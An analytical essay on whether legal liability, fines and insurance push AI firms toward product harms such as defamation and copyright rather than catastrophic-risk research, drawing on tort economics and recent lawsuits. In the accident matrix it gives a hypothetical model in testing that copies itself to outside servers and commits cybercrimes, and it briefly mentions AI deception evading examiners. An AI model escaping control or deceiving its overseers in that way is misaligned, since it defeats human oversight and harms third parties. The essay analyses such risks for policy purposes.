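# Whether liability pressure steers AI firms toward product harms rather than catastrophic-risk research

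## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying money. An AI company's *liability pressure* is the expected total cost of court damages, regulatory fines and insurance premiums. Economists have long treated this pressure as a reason for firms to take care. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists liability law, market forces and regulation as the three usual incentives for making products safe.

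A more specific claim about AI is that liability pressure pushes firms to work on frequent harms that someone can trace to a product, such as defamation, privacy breaches and false answers, and gives them little reason to fund research on rare catastrophes. Most of that research concerns *alignment*, which means keeping advanced AI systems acting as people intend and detecting when they don't.

Parts of this claim appeared separately. Askell and colleagues noted that a firm will probably give the worst outcomes too little weight if its ability to pay caps what a disaster would cost it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who supports liability, came closest to stating the full claim. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he conceded that liability alone is a poor tool for supplying public goods, and that alignment research is a public good. Trout (2025) argued in *When Does Regulation by Insurance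 Work?* that competition pushes firms in the same direction, because correcting a chatbot's false answers wins customers but guarding against a rare disaster may not.

Two imagined cases show the contrast. In the first, a chatbot falsely tells a user that a named accountant went to prison for fraud, and the accountant sues the developer for defamation. The case involves one claimant, one firm and one sentence, which is recorded in the chat log. If the accountant wins, the firm pays for the damage to the accountant's reputation and perhaps punitive damages as well. The chatbot will make similar errors about other people, so the firm can estimate the yearly cost of these claims and compare it with the cost of a fix.

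In the second case an AI system spreads through computer networks and disables hospitals, banks and power companies in a dozen countries. The developer owes a duty of care to everyone whose body or property its activities foreseeably endanger, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security. The injured could therefore sue for negligence. But much of the loss would be lost income, and US courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress. Each claimant would also have to show that this developer's carelessness caused the loss, even though other companies ran the system and left their networks open to it. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that claimants abroad might win and still collect nothing if the developer owns little in their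 country. The damages could also exceed everything the firm owns, which would make it *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay in full and therefore indifferent to any loss beyond what it can pay.

In principle, the two cases could matter equally to a firm. Suppose a firm faces 1,000 small claims a year that cost it $3,000 each, and also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $30 billion disaster. The expected cost of each is $3 million a year. A firm that expected to pay for all the harm it caused, and cared only about the average, would spend as much to remove one risk as the other. People who make the claim think that firms respond to the first $3 million and to very little of the second.

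### Torts, damages and fines

Both lawsuits are *torts*. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, roughly as Weil defines it in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service lists its purposes as compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers. The claim about AI firms is about deterrence, and a tort system that promptly compensated every defamed accountant could still do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

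The most general tort is *negligence*. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

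Under *strict liability*, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. One branch is products liability, where someone injured by a defective product must show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Another covers abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's examples are a neighbour's pet tiger and a builder's dynamite. The owner of either must pay for the injuries it causes, even if the owner was careful.

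The difference matters for research because of what courts examine in negligence cases. Weil points out that when a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a car. By the same reasoning, a court would consider whether an AI developer ran the customary tests before release, but seldom whether building the system was reasonable in the first place. A firm that has taken the established precautions therefore gains little in court from discovering a new one. Strict liability would reward any precaution that prevented harm, including a new one. Weil wants courts to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In a 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan instead defends negligence as the better basis for liability, partly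 because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders.

A claimant who wins normally receives *compensatory damages*, which aim to restore what the claimant lost. In the Congressional Research Service's example, someone who negligently causes $3,000 of property damage may have to pay the owner $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to put a dollar value on. In exceptional cases of egregious conduct, a court may also award *punitive damages*, which statutes and the US Constitution can limit.

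A regulator's *fine* is paid to the state for breach of a duty, so a firm may owe one even when nobody has been injured. Fines could therefore address catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, if they are large enough to change what firms do. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, caps financial penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

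### Premiums, moral hazard and public goods

A firm can pass much of its liability to an insurer in return for a *premium*, a regular payment that replaces a large uncertain loss with a small certain cost. Whether this makes the firm safer depends on how the insurer sets the premium. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the examples of people who install sprinklers to get fire insurance and drive carefully to lower their car premiums. If the insurer looks only at a firm's size and sector, the firm does not lower its premium by being safer than its rivals. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) defends this crude pricing on the grounds that the premium still rises with the scale of the business, so it can limit how much risky business a firm takes on.

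Insurance also creates *moral hazard*, which means that a firm takes less care once someone else will pay for the accident. Insurers limit this with inspections, safety conditions, deductibles that leave part of each loss with the firm, and refusals to pay when the firm has broken the terms. Trout thinks insurance reduces harm on balance only where these measures more than offset the moral hazard.

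Economists would call the harm an *externality*, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, as when a customer uses a developer's system and a stranger suffers. Liability suits this problem well because it moves the cost back to whoever caused it. Alignment research is a *public good*. One firm's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, and once the idea is public, its discoverer cannot easily keep others from using it. Because part of the benefit goes to rivals, each firm has reason to let another pay for the research.

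Weil's concession rests on this distinction, and it holds even if courts could make an AI firm pay in full for any catastrophe it caused. The firm would then want research that lowered its own risk, but it would still ignore the value of that research to other developers and to the people they might harm. The shortage of research therefore has two separate causes, and a reform that removes one would leave the other in place. A catastrophe may be too large or too hard to trace for the law to make anyone pay for it, and even under full liability, firms would spend too little on knowledge that all of them can use.

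### Trout's matrix of accidents

Trout sorts accidents by victim, size and frequency. *Product accidents* hurt customers, and *non-product accidents* hurt third parties. Trout calls the large, rare accidents *catastrophic risks*. These happen suddenly and cost more than $100 million.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A consumer follows faulty advice from an AI model and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
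| **Large and rare (over $100 million)** | A company uses another firm's AI coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before people catch it and shut it down |

Trout leaves out small, rare accidents because they are the least worrying, and frequent disasters because firms already have strong reasons to avoid them. The matrix also leaves out deliberate attacks, because attackers cannot insure against their own attacks. It therefore doesn't cover a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help make a weapon, though many people who worry about AI catastrophes worry about this case.

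The $100 million threshold is low for this debate. Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, so a court could make any of them pay for a loss just above the threshold. The claim is most plausible for losses hundreds or thousands of times larger, and evidence about a $200 million accident may be of little use in judging those.

*Product harm* has to mean any frequent, limited harm that someone can trace to an AI output or feature, whether or not the victim is a customer. In the right-hand column of the matrix, copyright infringement injures an author who may never have used the model, and defamation, in the same cell, injures a person whom a user merely asked about. Both harms are frequent, limited in size and easy to trace to a particular output, which makes lawsuits practical. The claim therefore contrasts the two rows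 of the matrix. If it contrasted customers with third parties, it would wrongly exclude defamation and copyright infringement from product harm.

### The four premises

The claim breaks into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal pressure falls mainly on frequent, *attributable* harms, meaning those that a court can tie to a particular firm and a particular act or omission.
2. Firms' safety effort follows that pressure.
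3. The resulting effort does little for catastrophic-risk research, or displaces it.
4. No other incentive supplies enough of that research.

*Conclusion:* liability pressure steers AI firms toward product harms and leaves catastrophic-risk research underfunded.

The first two premises are about the direction in which liability steers firms, and both could be true without any loss to catastrophic-risk research. A firm might double its spending on product harms and leave its alignment team unchanged; the team's share of the safety budget would fall, but its output would stay the same. Liability harms this research only under the stronger half of premise 3, where work on product harms takes people and computing power away from it. Economists call this *crowding out*. Under the weaker half, liability merely fails to help the research, and the claim depends entirely on premise 4. If premise 2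 were false, liability would not be steering firms, but the research could be just as short of money.

Premise 1 is about where most of the pressure falls, so one large judgment would not overturn it, though a pattern might. Courts could, for example, start to award damages for a *near miss* (an incident whose cause could also have produced a catastrophe) in proportion to the disaster that nearly followed. Heavy fines for neglecting safeguards against catastrophe would also count against the premise, as would lower insurance premiums for firms with better alignment testing.

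Premise 2 could fail in two ways. Firms might respond to lawsuits by hiring lawyers and adding disclaimers without changing their systems, or they might improve their systems for reasons unrelated to the law. Trout stresses that safety work is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement, so a fall in false answers after a wave of lawsuits is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused it. Defamation is a better test because the person defamed is usually not a customer, so the firm doesn't risk losing their business. If firms worked just as hard to prevent defamation in places where nobody could sue them, the law would not be their reason for doing so.

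The weaker half of premise 3 would be doubtful if methods that firms developed against product harms also kept much more capable systems under control. Steady or growing catastrophic-risk research at the firms under the heaviest legal pressure would count against the stronger half. Displacement could also take forms that spending figures alone would not show. Weil granted in an online comment that liability might lead companies to eliminate the small warning incidents without doing much about the underlying danger. Ramakrishnan expects fear of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks.

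Premise 4 is the hardest to test, because it depends on what counts as enough. For care in general, Trout uses the economist's standard, under which a firm should keep adding precautions until the next one costs as much as it is worth to society. Nobody can calculate that point for a catastrophe that has never happened. Support for research that doesn't depend on liability could count against the premise, whether it comes from government grants and prizes, philanthropy, or the convictions of the people who run and staff AI firms. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but describe this as a worst case that they do not find plausible. If this outside support covered most of the promising research that scientists propose, and continued when competition between firms grew fiercer, it would matter much less that legal pressure favors work on product harms.

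## Why a lawsuit prices some harms and not others

A harm costs a firm money only if someone has the right to sue and can prove that the firm caused the loss and, in a negligence case, that it failed to take a precaution it should have taken. The courts must also still be functioning when the case is ready, and the firm must have enough money to pay. Premise 1 is, in effect, that these conditions are usually met for a defamed accountant but not for the victims of a catastrophe.

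### From injury to payment

Some harms never reach a court because no individual can sue over them. Weil gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere with an election. Millions of voters may be a little worse informed, but none of them has the kind of injury that courts compensate. Few of the catastrophes that worry AI researchers are like this. An engineered epidemic or a failed power grid would injure a great many people in ways the law ordinarily recognizes.

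The need to prove causation also excludes some harms from liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta releases a model for anyone to download. If a terrorist group modifies the model and uses it to build a biological weapon, Meta could plausibly be liable. In another scenario, Chinese developers learn enough from the model to narrow the gap with the leading companies, OpenAI responds by moving faster and taking less care, and an OpenAI system then causes harm. Weil thinks no court could plausibly make Meta pay for that harm. If racing between developers is a large part of the danger, liability leaves much of the danger unpriced. Trout expects a similar problem when harm arises from interactions among many AI agents.

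Even where a firm directly caused a loss, the claimant has to show it. The defamed accountant can use the chat log as evidence, but the victim of a larger failure may need to know what the developer tested, what it found and who decided to go ahead. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI developers disclose so little about these things that courts will struggle to establish liability. Weil is more hopeful because he expects AI harms to be more concentrated than climate harms and easier to trace to a particular system. Economists prefer a tax for climate change because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. On Weil's view, the need to prove causation would defeat claims over some AI catastrophes, but courts could still deal with many others.

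In a negligence case, the claimant must also identify a precaution that the firm should have taken. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for deciding this in 1947, which *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Müller-Langer, 2008) expresses as B < PL. A defendant is negligent if the burden of the precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Economists read the formula as comparing the cost of one more precaution with the expected loss it would have prevented.

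In principle, this test easily justifies even expensive precautions against a catastrophe, because the loss, L, is so large. But the probability, P, is hard to estimate. If a chatbot defames people, a court can look at how often it has done so. Nobody has a comparable record for a disaster that has never happened, and the two sides' experts may give wildly different figures. Weil replies that the jury will at least know more than the developer did beforehand, because by then a particular system will have failed in a particular way.

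The last factor is the size of the loss, which most reliably keeps lawsuits from fully pricing a very large catastrophe. If the damages exceed everything the firm owns, the victims collect only part of them. Weil adds that after a bad enough disaster, with human extinction as the extreme case, the legal system may no longer function, and then they collect nothing. Neither problem depends on the kind of harm or the quality of the evidence. Most firms would pay far less than a trillion dollars for an act that caused a trillion dollars of damage, even if it was obviously negligent and perfectly documented.

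Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. A "disappearing defendant" escapes judgment, while a judgment-proof one loses the case but cannot pay. The distinction is useful here because better records and easier rules of proof would help against a firm that escapes judgment but not against one that cannot pay.

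### Shavell's model

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard account of firms that cannot pay. It starts from someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person has no reason to treat a $100,000 judgment as worse than a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

In symbols, let x be what a firm spends on care and p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. Let L be the loss if the accident happens and A the firm's assets, with A less than L. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss:

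x + p(x)L

The firm can never pay more than A, so it minimises

x + p(x)A

The firm weighs the probability of harm times its own assets (p times A), while society would want it to weigh that probability times the full loss (p times L). For society, another dollar of care is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, but the firm stops when another dollar would no longer cut its own expected payment by a dollar. If its assets are a tenth of the loss, it stops when one more dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

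Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. The utility might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, even though it would not build the plant if it had to pay for all of them. It may also spend too little on making the plant safe. Under strict liability, injurers with more assets take more care, and those with few enough assets take none.

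In the model, such a firm also has little reason to insure itself. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would go toward damages they would never have had to pay. Shavell shows that an injurer who cares only about the average outcome, and whose assets are less than the possible loss, buys no liability insurance unless required to. So a firm facing a loss far beyond its means would probably go uninsured and leave much of the judgment unpaid.

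So far we have assumed that the court always finds the injurer liable. Because liability can be hard to prove, we multiply by q, the chance that the court finds the injurer liable. The firm then weighs p × q × A, so the two kinds of failure compound each other.

### One research programme, two harms

A hypothetical example shows how this affects a research budget. Suppose false statements by an AI firm's chatbot harm 1,000 people a year, costing each of them $100,000, or $100 million in total. Some victims never sue and others settle for less than they lost, so the firm pays 60% of the total, or $60 million a year.

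The same firm also runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected loss to society of $1 billion a year. The firm can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, and a court would hold it liable half the time. Its own expected cost is therefore 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $100 billion, or $50 million a year.

Suppose a research programme costing $28 million a year could halve either harm without changing anything else. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a firm worth $1 trillion.

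| | False statements | Disaster, firm worth $100 billion | Disaster, firm worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss to society | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly cost to the firm | $60 million | $50 million | $500 million |
| What the programme saves society | $50 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| What the programme saves the firm | $30 million | $25 million | $250 million |
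| Does the firm spend the $28 million? | Yes | No | Yes |

The $100 billion firm pays for the research on false statements because it is worth $30 million to the firm and costs $28 million. It turns down the research on disasters because that is worth only $25 million to the firm, although it is worth ten times as much to society as the first programme. This is a small example of premise 1, and the firm would make the same choices even if nobody there were short-sighted or indifferent to strangers.

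But the result depends on how much the firm is worth. A firm worth $112 billion would break even on the disaster programme, and one worth $1 trillion would gain $222 million a year from it after costs. If the richer firm had only enough researchers for one programme, it would assign them to disasters rather than false statements. The same courts and law would then steer it toward catastrophic-risk research and away from work on product harms, the reverse of what the claim predicts.

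This objection is serious because some AI developers are that large, but its strength depends on the other two quantities. If a court would hold the trillion-dollar firm liable only one time in twenty, the programme would again save it $25 million, because the tenfold fall in its chance of losing the case would cancel the tenfold rise in its wealth. The firm would then refuse the programme.

Suppose a larger disaster caused a loss of $100 trillion. The firm can still lose only $1 trillion, so halving the risk still saves it $250 million a year, though the saving to society is now $50 billion. The firm would pay for the $28 million programme, but it would turn down a $300 million programme that did the same thing, even though the benefit to society would be more than 150 times the cost. A rich firm may therefore have reason to do some research on catastrophes, but far too little reason to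 do enough.

### How much AI firms could pay

Trout tested whether real AI firms are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court might award, by asking whether they could pay $20 billion. Trout takes this to be about the limit of commercial insurance, since the largest property and casualty policies run to a few billion dollars and a company with several of them might have up to $20 billion of coverage in total. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much. Besides their net assets, each had annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the low trillions.

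It is harder to tell which start-ups could survive a large judgment. Trout gives valuations of about $6 billion for the French developer Mistral, $60 billion for Anthropic, $80 billion for xAI and $300 billion for OpenAI, and thinks a sudden $20 billion judgment would probably bankrupt most start-ups. Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money, if the judgment did not frighten their investors away, and xAI had the backing of the world's richest man. These figures date from the first half of 2025, and OpenAI's yearly revenue had grown about eighteenfold in the two years to 2024, so they are a poor guide to which start-ups could survive such a judgment at the end of 2026. Trout's broader prediction that start-ups will probably end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all is more likely to hold.

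From this Trout concluded, reversing an earlier position, that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with AI firms' incentives. The race for market share and the spillovers from safety research seemed at least as important. The argument rests partly on the intuition that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

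The $20 billion test suits Trout's purpose of finding out what insurers could contribute, but it is less informative about catastrophes. The largest firms would have reason to fear paying the full amount of a $20 billion loss, or perhaps a $100 billion one, so if they neglect such risks, something other than judgment-proofness must explain it. But a firm with $300 billion would weigh less than a third of a $1 trillion loss. Judgment-proofness could therefore be a minor problem for losses that insurers can cover and a major one for larger losses. Trout accepts that the effect is real, since studies of environmental harm find strong evidence of it.

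It is also unclear whether the formula should use a firm's market value or its saleable assets. Much of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms, brand and staff. Trout points out that algorithms and brands may fetch little in a bankruptcy, and that staff can leave, since California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Claimants might therefore recover only a small part of a $300 billion valuation. But shareholders would lose all of it if the judgment destroyed the company, and deterrence depends on their loss. So it is probably better to use market value to estimate deterrence and saleable assets to estimate what victims would recover.

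Firms can also reduce the amount they stand to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that injurers can shield assets from liability. A parent company that puts a risky business into a separate subsidiary may lose only what the subsidiary owns, unless a court holds the parent liable. A trillion-dollar group could then respond to the risk of a disaster as a much smaller firm would.

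A company's wish to survive also affects how much care it takes. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its present assets. If a liability judgment is the most likely cause of bankruptcy, the firm may take more care than society would want. It takes even less care than Shavell's model predicts if the most likely cause is poor profits, because spending on safety then makes bankruptcy more likely. According to Trout, many AI start-ups are in this second position because they lose money quickly and falling behind a competitor threatens them more immediately than a rare lawsuit.

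In some models, limited assets can make a firm more careful. Shavell's 1986 model assumes that care takes effort rather than money, which doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) assumes that care costs money, and finds that an injurer at risk of bankruptcy may take too little care or too much. It may take too much because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway. Victims can no longer collect what the firm spent on safety, so in effect they bear part of the cost.

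Shavell accepted the point but replied that it matters less the lower the probability of harm. Beard's effect is real but negligible for rare catastrophes, as the example shows. With the research programme running, the $100 billion firm has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of causing the disaster and a 1-in-4,000 chance of causing it and then losing everything in court. The expected subsidy on its $28 million is therefore $7,000, far below the $3 million needed to change its decision. If its chance of ruin had been one in four, the subsidy would have been $7 million.

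### Which rule rewards new precautions?

In the example, the research programme lowered the chance of a disaster but not the chance that a court would hold the firm liable if one happened. This is roughly how strict liability works, since a careful firm still pays for the harm it causes. The calculation is different under negligence, because a firm that has taken due care owes nothing.

If a court would regard the $28 million programme as part of due care, the $100 billion firm expects to pay $50 million a year without it and nothing with it, even if the disaster happens. The programme now saves the firm $50 million, twice what it saved under strict liability, so the firm pays for it. In general, Shavell's model predicts that judgment-proofness reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability. An injurer who takes proper care escapes liability altogether, so firms start to take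 proper care at a lower level of wealth. In the example, the wealth at which a firm would fund the programme falls from $112 billion to $56 billion.

(This advantage depends on what care costs. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper on the same model, finds that a judgment-proof party takes more care under strict liability when care costs money. Research does cost money. But when the sum is tiny beside the firm's assets and ruin is so unlikely, the difference probably matters as little as Beard's subsidy.)

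Under a negligence rule, the research reduces a firm's liability only if a court would require it. If a court would not, a firm that takes the usual precautions already owes nothing, and the research saves it nothing. As Schäfer and Müller-Langer put it, care beyond the legal standard adds cost without reducing the compensation that the firm must pay. Even the trillion-dollar firm, which had $250 million a year to gain from the research under strict liability, would gain nothing from it under a negligence rule that did not require it. The objection based on rich firms is therefore much weaker under negligence than under strict liability.

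Weil prefers strict liability because negligence, in Weil's account, requires only well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe at arbitrarily high levels of capability, so the precautions that matter most may be undiscovered. Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a technical field that changes every few months.

Negligence law requires somewhat more than Weil's account suggests. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court held that the owner had still breached the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer therefore could not safely rely on the defense that its competitors were just as careless. If somebody published a cheap and effective way to monitor AI agents, a developer that ignored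 it would be in the tug owner's position, even if few competitors had adopted it.

The radio, however, already existed, while nobody has yet invented a reliable way to detect deception in a system more capable than its examiners. A claimant could argue that the developer was negligent in not doing the research. By Hand's formula the argument looks strong, since the programme would cost $28 million and prevent $500 million of expected loss. But the claimant would also have to show that the research would have succeeded in time to prevent this disaster, which is close to impossible for research that nobody did.

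Negligence liability should therefore spread known safety methods better than it produces new ones. Trout similarly distinguishes between research that improves established techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and exploratory research that may lead nowhere. A developer has a legal reason to keep up with established techniques, because a court may ask whether it used them. Many researchers think more capable systems will need the exploratory work, but negligence liability gives a firm little reason to pay for it.

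Vague standards reduce the difference between negligence and strict liability. The theory assumes that a firm knows exactly how much care the law requires, and Schäfer and Müller-Langer show that some of its results change when the standard is "muddy". No AI developer knows what a jury would expect of it after a disaster. Developers may therefore take more care than they think the law requires, to lower the risk of losing in court, and some of that extra effort could go into research. A firm that expects juries to blame it however careful it was is in much the same position as under strict liability.

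Negligence also leaves more of the remaining risk with the public than strict liability does. Schäfer and Müller-Langer give the example of an activity that is worth 100 to the person doing it, requires precautions costing 80 and still causes 30 of expected harm. Under negligence, this person takes the precautions, owes nothing for the harm and gains 20, while society loses 10. Under strict liability, they would also have to pay the 30, so they would give up the activity. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to build an AI system that stays dangerous after every reasonable precaution.

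Strict liability has its own weaknesses as an incentive for research. A discovery can save a firm no more than the firm could pay in damages, which is why the $100 billion firm turned the programme down. Courts can get past this limit only by making firms pay for the risk before a disaster happens, as Weil proposes to do through punitive damages for near misses. Strict liability also doesn't stop competitors from benefiting from a firm's discovery.

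Some theoretical evidence suggests that these spillovers weaken the case for strict liability in particular. *Innovation in Risky Industries under Liability Law* (Jacob, 2015) finds that strict liability and negligence give different incentives when a new technology changes both the cost of care and the level of risk. *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram, 2008) examines firms that invest in pollution control and finds that spillovers distort their incentives to innovate. The distortion is smaller under negligence than under strict liability, provided that the law sets the standard of care close enough to the best achievable level. One plausible reason is that a firm which must meet a standard gains from a cheaper way of meeting it, whether or not its competitors copy the method. A court or regulator can often measure pollution and work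 out a reasonable standard, but for the alignment of advanced AI, working out the standard is a large part of the research that still has to be done.

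## What AI firms are sued over and fined for

If premise 1 is right, most of the money AI firms have paid or stand to lose should relate to frequent harms that a court can trace to them. Claimants and regulators have brought cases for more than three years, and the record up to December 2026 broadly fits the premise, but not in every detail. Defamation, the standard example, has cost AI firms very little, and the largest payment so far was for pirated books rather than for anything a chatbot wrote.

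### Defamation

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a false account in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled against him without a trial. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault, and that he had no damages to recover.

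The ruling on fault is the most relevant to whether liability steers AI firms toward product harms. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that OpenAI called an expert to describe its efforts to reduce false answers, and that the judge relied on this evidence in finding no negligence. A firm that expects more such suits therefore has a legal reason to keep improving accuracy, even if it never pays a defamed person anything. It has just as much reason to display warnings, which also counted in OpenAI's favor and cost almost nothing.

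Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a much stronger case. It sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, because one falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River is apparently not a public figure, and it can name customers who left, including one who cancelled a $150,000 contract. It put its losses at $24.7 million for 2024 and at $110 million to $210 million in total, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court.

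Wolf River may recover far less than it claims. Quinn Emanuel notes that the cancelled contracts Wolf River has documented total hundreds of thousands of dollars. To win the rest, Wolf River would have to persuade a court that many other customers stayed away because of what they read.

The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and Google over what their AI said about him. He accused Meta of ignoring repeated warnings that its chatbot was linking him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 on undisclosed terms and reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. His suit against Google concerns false accusations, including of sexual assault. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 (Leonard, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*).

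As a public figure, Starbuck must still prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. It is unclear how this standard applies to text that no employee read before it appeared. Starbuck argues that Google deliberately built in a bias against him, and his evidence is output to that effect from Google's own chatbot. The judge called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) treats the theory as a new way of trying to prove malice.

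In a third suit against Google, James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. A federal judge let part of his case go ahead in September 2026. In an amended complaint the next month, he alleged that the false statements had continued until late September, long after he told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

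In Germany, by contrast, a Munich court held Google responsible for an AI Overview that confused two publishers with companies suspected of fraud. The court ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. Google was contesting the ruling in June 2026, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

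None of the American cases described here had produced an award of damages. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts only nine AI libel claims filed in US courts by June 2026. *When ChatGPT Lies* (Pope and Levine-Patton, 2026), a briefing for possible claimants, concludes that the early suits are struggling, especially where the firm had warned users or the claimant cannot prove harm.

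The defamed accountant in the earlier example would have the chat log as evidence but would still have to prove fault and loss, which most claimants have found difficult. A firm can therefore pay little even for a harm that is attributable to it.

### Privacy

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI ($15.6 million at the time, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The regulator had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without a legal basis and told people too little about it. It also faulted the company for not reporting a data breach and for having no way to check users' ages.

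On 18 March 2026, a Rome court annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the lead regulator for a company that handles data across borders is the one in the country where the company has its main European base. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. The court therefore held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

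The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Irish regulator will presumably now deal with the allegations, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened investigations in 2023. But the Italian fine had been the only final decision by any European privacy regulator about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

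Even a fine that courts uphold may take years to collect. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026) cites an estimate by the campaign group noyb that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines on major companies, with billions still under appeal. Noyb is a critic of the Irish regulator, and the share should rise as the appeals finish. Even so, adding up announced fines would have been a poor way for a firm to estimate its privacy costs in 2026.

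Fines also understate what a privacy regulator can do. The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI responded within weeks by adding a privacy notice, an opt-out and an age check, which bears on premise 2. Losing a national market even for a month could worry a firm more than a €15 million fine.

### Copyright

AI firms have paid the most over copyright. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works, and copyright owners had claimed for 91.3% of them by the end of March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. The settlement comes to about $3,100 per covered work before lawyers' fees.

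Copyright claims cost so much more than defamation claims partly because of how the law sets damages. A copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask an American court for damages within a range set by statute instead of proving a loss. The range usually starts at $750 a work and goes up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. At that maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, more than Trout's estimate of the company's value in early 2025. Hardly any jury would have awarded that much, but the possibility gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle.

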